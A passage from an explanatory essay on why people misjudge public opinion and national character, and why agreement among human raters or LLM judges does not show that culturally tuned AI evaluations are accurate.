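| India | 64.0% | 36.1% | 27.9 | 20.0% |
| Japan | 48.8% | 24.2% | 24.6 | 8.1% |
| Egypt | 30.5% | 27.4% | 3.1 | 13.1% |

All five guesses are too low, but only Japan and Egypt are in the wrong order. Across the 125 countries, the correlation between actual and guessed willingness is 0.73. The guessed differences between countries are smaller than the actual ones. For example, Myanmar and Egypt are 62 points apart in actual willingness but 33 in guessed willingness. For gender norms, Bursztyn and colleagues also found a strong correlation across countries and guessed differences that were too small.

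The correlation could arise without anyone knowing much about other people. If respondents simply assumed that others were like themselves, countries with more willing people would also have higher average guesses. To estimate how much this could contribute, we can divide the explained variance in Andre and colleagues' regression (0.090) by its slope (0.455). The result, about 0.20, means that willing people guessed roughly 20 points higher than unwilling ones. The share of willing people was 62 points higher in Myanmar than in Egypt, so Myanmar's average guess should be about 12 points higher. It was 33 points higher, so people in the two countries seem to have learned something about their compatriots beyond what they would guess from their own attitudes.

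People may also be able to tell which views are more common within their country. On average across the 60 countries in the gender survey, support for women's freedom to work was about 25 points higher than support for giving women priority in leadership hiring. The average guesses were in the same order, but the gap between them was only about 13 points. Different respondents judged the two statements, though, so this doesn't show that any one person would rank them correctly.

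A typicality question with two opposing responses makes little use of this knowledge, because the rater only has to decide which response most people in the country would give. In India, 64% were willing to pay, but only 20% of respondents thought that at least half were. If they had used those beliefs to choose between "people here would pay" and "people here would not", four out of five would have chosen wrongly. Most people were willing in 114 of the 125 countries, but most respondents thought so in only three of those: Mongolia, Myanmar and Uzbekistan.

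Japanese respondents would have done very well on the same question. Their average guess was 25 points too low, almost as far off as in India, but slightly fewer than half of Japanese people were willing, so the 92% who expected a minority were right. A choice between two responses doesn't show how far off people's guesses are. If everyone in a country underestimates support for a view by 26 points, they will still recognise it as the majority view when 80% hold it, but will take it for a minority view when 70% do.

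## Why do people misjudge their own society?

Raters can misjudge their country because other people hide what they think, because their own friends and relatives don't resemble the rest of the population, or because they choose a moderate figure when unsure of a percentage. These causes can bias a guess in opposite directions, and only some of the resulting errors are stereotypes.

### When people hide their views

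Suppose most men in a company would like to take paternity leave, but each thinks his colleagues would disapprove. None of them takes it or mentions wanting to, so each man concludes that the others disapprove. This is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people privately disagree with a norm, follow it in public, and mistake everyone else's conformity for agreement. According to *I Want to but I Won't*, it weakens men's intentions to take paternity leave in Japan.

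Pluralistic ignorance pushes people's guesses about general opinion towards whatever view is safe to express. It misleads the majority as well as the minority, because both see the same public behaviour. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* simulates this process in a population where about 70% privately lean one way. Each simulated person expresses a compromise between stating their true attitude and not standing out, and estimates general opinion from what eight neighbours express. Majorities can then misjudge their own size, under conditions similar to those that make expressed opinions strongly contagious.

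Outside simulations, the best evidence comes from the Saudi husbands who became more willing to help their wives look for work after learning that more men approved than they had thought. We would expect this change in behavior if they had been holding back because they thought other men disapproved.

When Geiger and colleagues compared 55 countries, people underestimated others' willingness to pay for climate action slightly more in "loose" cultures than in "tight" ones, which enforce norms strictly. We might expect the opposite if fear of disapproval were the main cause everywhere. But few people anywhere risk much by supporting climate action, so this may be a poor test for norms about family or religion. In *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, Gelfand (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that accurate information works best as a remedy in loose cultures, while tight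 cultures need to make speaking up less risky.

Many researchers use "pluralistic ignorance" to mean the error itself, whatever its cause. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, use the term whenever people in a majority underestimate how many others agree with them. Such an error doesn't show that anyone is hiding their views.

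Misjudgment is also difficult to measure. Researchers have often subtracted each person's own attitude from the attitude that person attributes to others. A man who strongly favours leave (6 on the scale) and thinks his colleagues slightly favour it (4) then gets the same score as one who slightly favours it (4) and thinks his colleagues are against it (2). Either man could also be right about his colleagues, so researchers need the colleagues' private views to tell whether he has misjudged them.

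People may even hide those views from researchers. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot that learned norms by asking people could end up following norms that many of them would like to abandon. If people hide their views, their answers about what they themselves think would also be wrong, and comparing those with their answers about what is typical wouldn't reveal the problem.

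### Assuming that others agree

*False consensus* is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* asked people questions about the meanings of words, including animals and politicians, and had them predict how many others would give the same answer. People expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them whether actual agreement was close to zero or as high as 80%, and their predictions rose only when agreement was higher still. The result shows how strongly people can assume that others agree with them, although they have more reason to notice disagreement about values than about word meanings.

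We can work out what this would do to guesses about a country. If a share p of the population holds a view, and everyone expects a share a to agree with them, then

average guess = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p).

In the promotion example, 60 in 100 people would apply. If a is two-thirds, those people guess 67% and the others guess 33%, so the average guess is 53%. As long as a is above one half, the average stays on the correct side of 50% but moves closer to it.

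The average understates the effect on a typicality question. The 60 would all say that applying is typical, and the 40 would all say that holding back is, so each rater would give the same answer as on an own-view question. Asking about the country would therefore not reduce the bias from *PLURAL*'s unrepresentative sample.

People's actual guesses about how many others are willing to act on climate change depend less on their own views, since willing people guessed only about 20 points higher than unwilling ones. False consensus also can't explain why willing people underestimate this number, because it would lead them to overestimate it.

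### Judging a country by the people one knows

People also learn what others think from friends, relatives and colleagues. In *Socializing social sampling models*, students' knowledge of their own social circle predicted their estimates of what was normal better than the whole student population's behaviour did. A rater could therefore describe their own acquaintances accurately and still be wrong about the country.

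The main reason is *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to associate with each other. Landgren and colleagues modelled its effect on estimates of public opinion. In one of their models, if someone who holds a view is r times as likely to know a given person who shares it as a given person who doesn't, the share of people holding that view among their acquaintances is

r × p / (r × p + 1 − p).

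Suppose r is 2 for everyone in the promotion example. Among the acquaintances of those who would apply, 120/160, or 75%, would also apply. Among the acquaintances of those who would hold back, only 60/140, or 43%, would apply. The two groups' guesses differ by 32 points, yet the average guess is 62%, close to the true 60%. Equally strong homophily on both sides makes raters disagree but hardly changes their average guess, provided the sample includes both sides in the right proportions.

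The average guess can be wrong if one side is much more insular than the other. Landgren and colleagues tested this against a survey of 6,119 Americans reported in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022). In that survey, 67% supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, but the average guess was that 37% did. Republicans' guesses were furthest off, but Democrats also guessed much too low.

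Even very lopsided homophily can hardly produce an error that large. Suppose every opponent knew only other opponents and guessed that support was 0%, while supporters' acquaintances were a perfect cross-section of the country. The average guess would still be 0.67 × 67%, or 45%. For the average to fall to 37%, supporters would have to know disproportionately many opponents, and there is no good evidence that supporters of climate policy prefer to associate with opponents. Gaps of 25 to 30 points, close to those in the survey, appeared in only about 6% of the possible combinations of homophily in one model and 3% in the other.

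*The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* explains how a few very well-connected people can make a rare view look common to everyone else. In a village of ten, two people might hold an unusual view. If each of the other eight knows only those two and one other villager, two of the three people each of them knows hold the view, although only 20% of the village does. Television presenters and popular social media accounts can play the same role in a country.

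In a simulation, Landgren and colleagues swapped opponents of climate policy into the best-connected positions. With fewer than 10% of positions swapped, both supporters and opponents underestimated support, as they do in the survey. But American television doesn't clearly fit the assumption that opponents hold the best-connected positions. An earlier study by Landgren's group found that CNN's coverage of climate policy was overwhelmingly positive and Fox News's overwhelmingly critical, with no clear tilt against the policies overall.

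People can also misjudge groups they belong to. YouGov found that members of minority groups in the United States were no better than other people, and often worse, at guessing their own group's size. Black Americans put the Black share of the population at 52% on average, several times the true figure. People who mostly know members of their own group might well guess too high, but fear of minorities can't explain this overestimate.

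### Hedging an uncertain percentage

Americans also estimate that more than 15% of the population is Muslim, when the true share is about 1%, and that about 60% is Christian, when it is over 70%. Explanations based on fear or media coverage address only one group at a time. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017) noticed in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* that people overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones on almost every topic, and they proposed a single explanation for this pattern.

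Someone who has met hardly any Cambodian Americans has good reason to think there are few of them. But one person's acquaintances are a small sample, and most groups that people hear about are larger. A sensible guess therefore lies between personal experience and the size of a typical group. Guessing this way produces systematic errors even in people whose information is unbiased.

Landy and colleagues calculate the guess in *log-odds*. The odds of a share p are p/(1 − p), so a share of 80% has odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, which is 0 for 50%, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones. The log-odds of a person's guess are then

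γ × ln(p/(1 − p)) + (1 − γ) × ln δ.

Here p is the share as the person perceives it, and δ is the odds of the share they would expect before knowing anything specific, called the *prior*. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when people trust their own information more. Converted back into a percentage, the guess is

δ^(1−γ) × p^γ / (δ^(1−γ) × p^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If people start with a prior of 50% (δ = 1) and give it the same weight as what they perceive (γ = 0.5), they guess 25% when they correctly perceive a share of 10%, and 75% when they correctly perceive a share of 90%.

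The model fits estimates of population groups well. Landy and colleagues applied it to a survey in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated what share of the population belonged to groups such as immigrants, Christians and people over 65. Average guesses were typically about 17 percentage points from the true share, but only 6 from the model's prediction. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. They found the same errors when they asked how many Americans have a valid passport or own a washing machine, which people are unlikely to misjudge out of prejudice.

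If hedging is a response to uncertainty, people who know less should hedge more. Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018), in *The psychophysics of society*, tested this by asking 400 Americans to estimate the sizes of 24 groups. On average, participants overestimated all 14 groups that made up less than half the population and underestimated all 10 that made up more. Those with less political knowledge or weaker number skills shifted their estimates further towards the middle, as the model predicts.

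A perception gap can therefore mislead us about what people believe. In the same study, participants guessed that 73% of American adults had finished high school, when the figure was 88%. But the model predicts that people who knew the true figure and hedged as much as these participants did would guess 69%, so if anything, the participants thought the share was higher than it is.

Hedging towards 50% would also do little harm in a pairwise comparison. It makes a majority look smaller but never turns it into a minority, because it multiplies the log-odds by a positive number, which can't change their sign. A rater who perceives 80% and reports 67% would still choose the right response.

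For the same reason, a pull towards 50% can't explain the climate results, where 69% were willing to pay and the average guess was 43%. Pulling 69% towards 50% can't take the guess below 50%, however little weight people give to their own information. The prior would have to be below 43%, and about 20% if people weighted it equally with their own information.

A pessimistic prior fits part of the pattern across countries. If we choose γ = 0.41 and a prior of 25% to match the average guesses in Myanmar and Egypt, the formula predicts 42% for Brazil, where people guessed 43%, and 40% for India, where they guessed 36%. It does worse for Japan, predicting 34% when people guessed 24%. But we fitted that prior to the guesses, so it describes people's pessimism without explaining it. Landgren and colleagues warn that it is circular to infer a prior from misperception and then use it to explain the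 misperception. An explanation would have to identify the source of the pessimism, such as supporters staying silent or news coverage that favours opponents.

Hedging doesn't fully explain why people misjudge the size of population groups either. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) point to experiments in which people saw sets of Black and White faces. When 45% of the faces were Black, participants estimated more than 50%, which shouldn't happen if they were hedging towards a prior of 50% or less. They also overestimated a 25% share of Black faces more than a 25% share of White faces. Kardosh and Sklar argue that minorities stand out, so people notice and remember them more. They accept that hedging matters too, but their results show that some of the error arises before people give a percentage.

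### Exaggerating what makes a country different

Hedging makes countries look more alike than they are. In Bordalo and colleagues' model of stereotypes, people give extra weight to whatever is distinctive, which would make countries look more different than they are.

Suppose 30% of people in one country think that adult children should live with their parents, compared with 10% in a neighbouring country. If people weight each view's share in their own country by its ratio to the neighbour's share, this view gets 0.30 × 30/10 = 0.90 and the opposite view gets 0.70 × 70/90 = 0.54. They then believe that 0.90/1.44, or about 62%, of their compatriots hold the first view, when only 30% do.

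The same calculation can be written in log-odds, where θ is the power that sets the strength of the distortion (1 in this example):

perceived log-odds = home log-odds + θ × (home log-odds − comparison log-odds).

People's estimate of the share in their own country therefore moves away from the share in the country they compare it with. If people in the neighbouring country made the opposite comparison, they would believe that only 3% of their compatriots held the view, so a real difference of 20 points would look like one of about 60.

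Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea with T-shirts. They showed 301 participants groups of 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds, then paid them for accurate answers about the shirt colours. For some participants, each group had 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. For others, the girls' shirts stayed the same but the boys' green shirts were blue, so only girls wore green. The share of participants who named the less common colour as a group's most common one was 35% when both groups wore the same colours and 46% when they didn't. On average, participants correctly remembered slightly more purple shirts than green ones in the first case, but slightly fewer purple shirts than green or blue ones in the second.

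Changing the comparison group thus changed what people believed about a group that had stayed the same. But the effect was much smaller than in the 62% example. Since no boy wore green, weighting by the full ratio would have led participants to believe that every girl did, but the remembered difference between the two colours changed by only about 1.3 shirts. The 62% example shows the direction of the distortion but is a poor guide to its size.

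Beliefs about American politics follow the same pattern. Bordalo and colleagues compared the positions of liberals and conservatives, or of supporters of the two main parties, with what people believed those positions were. People exaggerated the difference between the groups in 109 of 111 comparisons. The error was largest when the answers that most distinguished a group were rare within it. For example, conservatives averaged 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 6 when asked how much it matters morally whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person, but people put the typical conservative at 3.15. Low answers most distinguished conservatives from liberals, but few conservatives gave them. On whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, the most distinctive answer was also the most common, and people were off by only 0.09.

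Some of this exaggeration may come from how the questions were worded. One of the two surveys asked about a "typical" liberal or conservative, and Bordalo and colleagues treated the answers as beliefs about the average. Respondents who took "typical" to mean "distinctive" would seem to exaggerate even if they were right about the average. The T-shirt experiment avoids this problem because participants had to say how many shirts they saw.

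### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the view about living with parents, using assumptions chosen only for illustration.

| Assumption | Average guess where 30% hold the view | Average guess where 10% hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Half of those who hold the view hide it, and people judge by what they see | 15% | 5% |
| Everyone expects two-thirds of people to agree with them | 43% | 37% |
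| Everyone is twice as likely to know a given person who shares their view | 26% | 7% |
| People hedge towards 50% with equal weights | 40% | 25% |
| People compare the two countries and weight each share by its ratio | 62% | 3% |

Contrast means exaggerating what sets one's own country apart. It is the only explanation under which people's guesses would make countries look much further apart than they are. For climate action and gender norms, the guessed differences between countries were smaller than the actual ones, which is evidence against contrast as the main cause. In Myanmar, for example, contrast would have led people to overestimate their compatriots' unusually high willingness to pay, but they underestimated it by more than 30 points.

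This doesn't rule out a weaker contrast effect, since the same person can exaggerate a difference and then hedge. Someone who arrived at 62% through contrast and then hedged halfway towards 50% in log-odds would report 56%, which is modest but still on the wrong side of 50%. Researchers could detect the contrast by changing only the comparison society. If Japanese raters gave different estimates for Japan after thinking about the United States than after thinking about South Korea, hedging couldn't explain the difference.

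Hedging and false consensus both move average guesses towards the middle, but false consensus also makes guesses depend on people's own views. Homophily has a similar effect because people's acquaintances tend to share their views, so researchers would also need to ask about respondents' acquaintances. If people who hold a view and people who reject it give the same low estimate of its popularity, neither false consensus nor homophily is likely to be the main cause. Pluralistic ignorance could still be the cause, and researchers can test for it by checking whether people express the view less often in public than in private.

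No one has run these tests on typicality ratings of national values. The climate survey asked for a number and didn't mention other countries. A question about what is "typical of Japan" may well bring them to mind, so contrast could matter more for these ratings than it did there.

### Which errors are stereotypes?

False consensus is the tendency to assume that others share our views, so people who disagree about a value will also disagree about what their compatriots think. It therefore doesn't produce national stereotypes, which have to be widely shared. Beliefs based on acquaintances also vary, unless the raters all know similar people. Hedging does produce a shared error, but that error isn't a belief about the nation, since hedging affects estimates about washing machines too.

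The clearest case of a false stereotype comes from comparing one's own society with another. People exaggerate a real difference between the two and end up with a shared picture of their country's typical citizen that most citizens don't fit.

Pluralistic ignorance is harder to classify. Employees in Japan who wrongly think their colleagues oppose paternity leave have misread their workplace, without necessarily believing anything about Japanese people in general. But if supporters of leave stay silent in most workplaces, people may come to see opposition to it as part of the national character. The false belief is then also a national stereotype, even if nobody has compared Japan with another country.

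## Does agreement among raters show that they are right?

Raters who rely on a national stereotype will tend to agree with each other whether or not it is true, because a stereotype is by definition a belief that many people share. Psychologists have asked thousands of people to describe their typical compatriot, to measure how closely raters can agree and still be wrong.

### The typical compatriot

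In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people, most of them students, to rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 five-point scales. One scale, for example, ran from "anxious, nervous, worrying" to "at ease, calm, relaxed". This questionnaire, the National Character Survey, has one scale for each of the 30 traits in a standard personality test. The traits belong to five broad factors: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

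Individual raters from the same culture agreed only modestly. The median reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between cultures, was .17, about half the usual agreement between two people rating someone they both know well. But each culture had about 81 raters, and their averages had a reliability of .96 to .97 for the five factors and a median of .94 for the 30 traits. A second panel of the same size would therefore have produced almost the same averages. Men and women also gave similar descriptions, as did students at different universities in the same country.

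Terracciano and colleagues then compared these averages with ratings of 11,479 individuals by someone who knew them well, and with self-reports from another 25,732 people. Across cultures, the median correlation between the perceived and the assessed level of a trait was .04. How anxious or orderly people considered their compatriots was thus almost unrelated to how anxious or orderly those compatriots were.

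Raters at three Canadian sites, for example, agreed closely about the typical Canadian, with correlations of .89 to .92 between their profiles, but their description was unrelated to Canadians' assessed personalities (−.03). Canadians and Americans had similar assessed profiles (.66), yet their descriptions of their own typical citizens were negatively correlated (−.53). The questionnaire hadn't prompted this contrast, because participants described their own culture before learning that they would also rate Americans.

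People also saw cultures as further apart than they seem to be. They rated the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points higher on conscientiousness than the typical Indonesian, while the largest difference between any two cultures in observers' ratings of individuals was 8 points. Ten points is one standard deviation in both figures, but of ratings of typical people in the first and of individual personalities in the second, so the true exaggeration may be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

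In the climate survey, people's guesses made countries look too similar. In the character survey, the word "typical", which *PLURAL* also used, may have encouraged raters to contrast cultures. But their ratings didn't put the cultures in roughly the right order, as they would have if raters had merely exaggerated real differences.

### Why more raters don't remove a shared error

We can split any rating into three parts:

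rating = truth + shared error + individual error.

The *shared error* is the part of the error that a country's raters have in common. The rest, the individual error, differs from rater to rater and averages to zero. If individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the error they leave in the average of n ratings has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Adding raters therefore shrinks this error but leaves the shared error unchanged.

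In the promotion example, 60 in 100 people would apply, but people believe on average that only 35 would, so the shared error is −25 points. Suppose individual guesses also scatter around 35 with a standard deviation of 20. The typical total error of the average of n guesses is then √(25² + 20²/n).

| Number of raters | Typical error from individual differences (points) | Typical total error (points) |
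|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 25.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 25.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 25.0 |

With 100 raters, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 31 to 39. It would look precise and be nowhere near 60.

Reliability doesn't reveal this problem, because it only compares the individual errors with everything the raters have in common, which is the truth and the shared error together. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of n raters has reliability

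r_n = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For r = .17 and n = 81, it gives 13.77/14.6, or .94, matching the median that Terracciano and colleagues found for the 30 traits. The formula also reproduces the extremes. Reliability rises from .09 for one rater to .89 for 81 raters on the least reliable scale, and from .30 to .97 on the most reliable.

The result would be .94 whether the raters' common beliefs were entirely accurate or entirely unfounded. To tell which, we need a separate measure of the truth. If the raters had no shared error, their averages would correlate with the truth at √.94, or .97. If their shared beliefs were unrelated to the truth, the correlation would be zero. The observed correlation of .04 is close to zero, and disagreement among raters can't explain why it is so low, because averaging has removed most of its effect.

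Even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out a shared error in level, since it would stay perfect if people in every country guessed 25 points too low.

### A second survey with the same scales

Raters who describe a "typical" compatriot may have different people in mind, such as a young man or an old woman. In *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*, McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013) therefore asked 3,323 people in 26 cultures about a typical person of a specified sex and age group (adolescent, adult or old), then averaged the answers for each culture.

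The new descriptions resembled the old ones, with a median correlation of .50 between the two surveys' profiles of the same culture. But their overall correlation with assessed personality was only .12. McCrae and colleagues attributed this small correlation to a grain of truth in the stereotypes, accounting for perhaps 1% or 2% of the differences people perceive between nations.

The 30 scales are crude, with one question for each trait, but that can't be the whole explanation. When researchers used the same scales to study other stereotypes, beliefs about age groups correlated .74 with assessed personality, and beliefs about men and women correlated .67. People have plenty of chances to compare the young with the old, but few know another country well enough to compare it with their own. Even experience of two countries may not be enough to make people's judgments accurate. In an earlier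 study, people who had lived for at least three years in both the United States and the Philippines agreed with one another about how Americans and Filipinos differ, but their judgments matched the national stereotypes rather than the differences in self-reported personality.

Some shared errors may come from facts that everyone knows. Across 49 cultures, raters tended to see the typical inhabitant of a hotter country as warmer in personality, with a correlation of .54. They also tended to see people in rich countries as conscientious, although assessed conscientiousness didn't rise with wealth. Every rater knows whether their country is hot or rich, so if they use that knowledge to judge character, they will all make the same mistake, and adding more raters won't correct it.

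### Better results around the Baltic

Researchers around the Baltic Sea found more accuracy when they had people describe themselves and their typical compatriot on the same 30 scales. McCrae and colleagues report that the two descriptions agreed significantly in four of nine samples (Poles, Finns, Russians and adult Estonians), with correlations between .39 and .52.

It makes sense to compare stereotypes and self-ratings on the same scales, because even when people describe themselves on both the short questionnaire and the full personality test, the median correlation between matching traits is only .55. Hřebíčková, Mõttus and colleagues (2018), in *How accurate are national stereotypes?*, tested how much this matters in five Central European countries. Stereotypes had a median correlation of −.09 with the full test and .24 with self-ratings on the short questionnaire. Some of the increase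 could come from shared wording, since an odd translation of a scale would affect both the stereotypes and the self-ratings.

Hřebíčková and colleagues also ranked neighbouring countries on each trait, once by stereotype and once by self-rating, and compared the two rankings. The median correlation was .57 in five countries from the Baltic study but only .18 in Central Europe. In the Baltic study the same people rated both themselves and their typical compatriot, while in Central Europe the two sets of ratings came from different people, so false consensus could have raised the Baltic figure.

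There is some evidence that correlations were higher because the same people gave both ratings. The researchers repeatedly shuffled participants' nationalities at random to create made-up nations. In Central Europe, 95% of the resulting correlations lay between about −.43 and .43. In the Baltic data, where the same people gave both ratings, the range was about −.30 to .54, so even made-up nations tended towards agreement. The real correlations for Finland, Belarus and Lithuania were still above the Baltic range, while in Central Europe only Poland's was above that region's range.

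Hřebíčková and colleagues conclude that national stereotypes are generally accurate. That seems too strong, because the median among independent raters is .18 and they cite a guideline that treats anything below .25 as inaccurate. But their results do show that the .04 from the first survey is partly a product of its method. If the accuracy in the Baltic result comes from false consensus, that result is little help to researchers with an unrepresentative panel.

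The same-scale data also support the finding that people exaggerate the differences between nations. In the Baltic region, nationality accounted for a median of 12.3% of the variation in ratings of typical compatriots, but 2.7% of the variation in self-ratings. These shares also depend on how much people within each country differ, so they don't give the exact size of the exaggeration.

### From personality to values

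All of these studies are about personality traits, so applying them to ratings of national values is an inference. McCrae and colleagues explicitly limit their conclusion to personality. Some critics also argue that the self-reports are at fault, not the stereotypes. Beliefs about attitudes can order countries much more accurately, as the correlation of .73 in the climate survey shows. The .04 is therefore not an estimate of how accurate *PLURAL*'s raters were, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same for their ratings as for ratings of personality.

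*The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased* (Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues, 2018) also provides direct evidence of shared error about values. It reports four studies with 1,763 participants in Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom. In the first, 210 German students rated how important ten values were to themselves and to their country, on a scale from 1 to 6. On average, they rated power 2.94 for themselves but 4.94 for Germany, and benevolence 5.39 for themselves but 4.17 for Germany.

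Students may well care less about power than other Germans do, so that comparison alone doesn't show a misperception. But Hanel and colleagues also compared people's beliefs about others in their city or country with the values those others reported. Participants underestimated how much their compatriots cared about the most important values and overestimated how much they cared about the least important ones. These errors were medium to large and ran in the same direction in all three countries, so averaging people's answers wouldn't remove them. A general belief that other people are more selfish than oneself seems to explain the errors better than national stereotypes do.

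### Agreement in AI evaluations

AI researchers often treat agreement among raters as a sign of good data. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) cites a warning from the data-labelling company Toloka AI that this belief is common in the industry but not always correct. Agreement helps researchers decide how many raters they need, because low agreement means a small panel's average will be imprecise. But it doesn't show whether a larger panel would be closer to the truth.

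*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports a single-rater reliability of .27 among three experts and takes this to mean that about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflects true differences between the responses. But the 27% also includes any error the experts shared, so true differences could explain less. The remaining 73% comes partly from the experts' different clinical approaches, not just from carelessness. Similarly, raters who interpret "typical" differently would agree less even if none of them were wrong about their country.

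If researchers have trusted answers, they can measure how strongly raters' errors correlate, and not just their ratings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did this for ten automated judges that chose the better of two responses. The judges were five language models, each used with two kinds of prompt. The average correlation ρ between the judges' errors was .21. They estimated how many independent judges the ten were worth with the formula

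effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

which gives about 3.5. The denominator has the same form as in the Spearman–Brown formula, but the correlation now has the opposite implication. Correlated ratings make an average more reliable, whereas correlated errors mean that each additional judge adds less information. If everything the 81 raters in the character survey had in common were error, they would be worth only 5.5 independent raters, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/.17, or about 5.9.

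Agreement between two methods can mislead for the same reason. Agarwal and colleagues tested their models against both human raters and GLOBE scores. GLOBE's scores for what people in a society are like also come from reports about other people, and they partly match national stereotypes. For example, a nation's perceived conscientiousness correlates at .65 with GLOBE's measure of how much people there plan ahead. A model could therefore do well on both tests by matching the same perception.

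Statistical significance doesn't show that the raters are right either. The low p-values in *PLURAL* show that the raters' preference for the tuned model in India and Japan is unlikely to be due to chance. But if most people in a country share a false belief, a larger sample makes the wrong answer more significant. Judging by the climate survey, one randomly selected Indian would have a 20% chance of being right about whether most Indians are willing to pay, but the majority in a random group of 11 would be right only about 1% of the time.

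## What should the ratings be checked against?

Researchers who compare a national stereotype with people's descriptions of themselves usually treat the self-descriptions as the truth. Some psychologists think the self-descriptions are less trustworthy than the stereotype. Others argue that what people believe about their society is part of its culture, so a typicality rating can measure that belief well even when the rating is a poor guide to what people value.

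### Judging yourself by the people around you

A woman who is always ten minutes late will call herself unpunctual if her friends arrive on time, and punctual if they arrive half an hour late. This is the *reference-group effect*. People rate themselves against those around them, so the same behaviour gets different ratings in different countries.

In a simple version, people subtract some part of the local average from their own level:

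self-rating = own level − w × local average.

A country's average self-rating is then (1 − w) times the local average. If w is 0, self-ratings show the real differences between countries. If w is 0.5, they show half of each difference, and if w is 1 they show none, because people everywhere rate themselves as about average. If w is above 1, people overcorrect, and the most punctual country has the lowest average self-rating.

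Some survey results seem to contradict other evidence. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) mention in *Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries* that Chinese respondents claim more influence over their government than Mexicans do, although Mexico ranked 81 places above China on *The Economist*'s democracy index. People in poorer countries with shorter life expectancy also rate themselves as more conscientious, even though within a country conscientious people tend to live longer and have more successful careers.

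In the best-known test of the effect, from 2002, Steven Heine and colleagues asked Canadians who knew Japan and Japanese people who knew Canada to rate how independent and interdependent they were. Participants were told to compare themselves with Japanese people, with Canadians, or with nobody in particular. The ratings showed the expected pattern, with Canadians more independent, only when participants compared themselves with the other culture.

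As Mõttus and colleagues point out, participants may have compared themselves with a stereotype. A Canadian who thinks of Japanese people as conformists will feel independent next to them, whatever Japanese people are actually like. The experiment shows that the comparison group affects self-ratings, but we can't tell from it which set of ratings is correct unless we assume that people know what the other group is like.

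### When stereotypes seem to do better

Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, looked for a standard that doesn't depend on how people describe themselves. They collected behavioural and demographic facts that should go with conscientiousness, such as walking speed, the accuracy of public clocks and life expectancy. They compared these facts with three measures of each country's conscientiousness: self-reports, reports by people who knew the person, and perceptions of national character. The facts correlated strongly with the perceptions of national character but not with either kind of report about individuals.

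If Heine and colleagues are right, the correlation of .04 between national stereotypes and assessed personality may reflect flaws in the assessments more than inaccuracy in the stereotypes. Terracciano and colleagues used self-reports and reports by acquaintances as their standard, the same two measures that failed here.

But raters could produce this result just by inferring a country's conscientiousness from its wealth. Richer countries tend to have more accurate clocks and longer lifespans, so the ratings would correlate with both even if conscientiousness had nothing to do with either.

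It is also unclear what conscientiousness should predict about whole countries. Mõttus and colleagues cite a famous American example. States with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −.53), although immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate (.12). This was because immigrants had settled in states where other people were better educated. Similarly, conscientious people may live longer than their neighbours even if conscientious countries do not have higher life expectancy, since life expectancy also depends on hospitals and clean water.

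### Thirty imaginary people

Mõttus and colleagues measured local standards directly by having everyone rate the same people. They gave 2,965 university students in 21 countries short descriptions, called *anchoring vignettes*, of 30 imaginary people. One described Alex, who works at least 12 hours a day, last took a holiday five years ago and dreams of becoming the manager. The students first rated themselves on six aspects of conscientiousness, then rated the people in the vignettes on the same five-point scales.

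If students in one country rate Alex as less ambitious than students elsewhere do, they probably have a stricter standard for ambition. Researchers can correct for this by recording where students place themselves relative to the people in the vignettes. Suppose two students both rate themselves 4. The first rates the people in three vignettes 2, 3 and 5, which puts her between the second and the third. The other rates the same people 3, 4 and 5, which puts him level with the second. After the correction, he ranks lower than she does.

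The students' standards were fairly similar. Their country (or, in China's case, their city) explained a median of 4% of the variation in ratings of the imaginary people, compared with 9% for self-ratings. In the formula above, local standards reverse the order of countries only if w is greater than 1. If it were, ratings of identical people would differ more between countries than self-ratings do, and in countries where students judged themselves harshly, they would also judge Alex harshly, but neither happened. Of the 30 correlations between self-ratings and ratings of the imaginary people, six were statistically significant, and three of those were negative.

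Correcting for local standards changed little. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a median correlation of .86, samples moved about two places on average, and richer countries still had lower scores.

This is good evidence against a large reference-group effect for conscientiousness, but the vignettes had to make sense from Benin to Japan, and many were rather abstract. Readers everywhere may rate a "very disciplined" person as equally disciplined because each imagines a local version. For one of the most specific vignettes, the ratings people gave it did correlate with their self-ratings as predicted, at .47. Earlier studies using the same method also found clear differences in standards for political influence and job satisfaction, so the result may not extend to values.

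### People who like the ends of the scale

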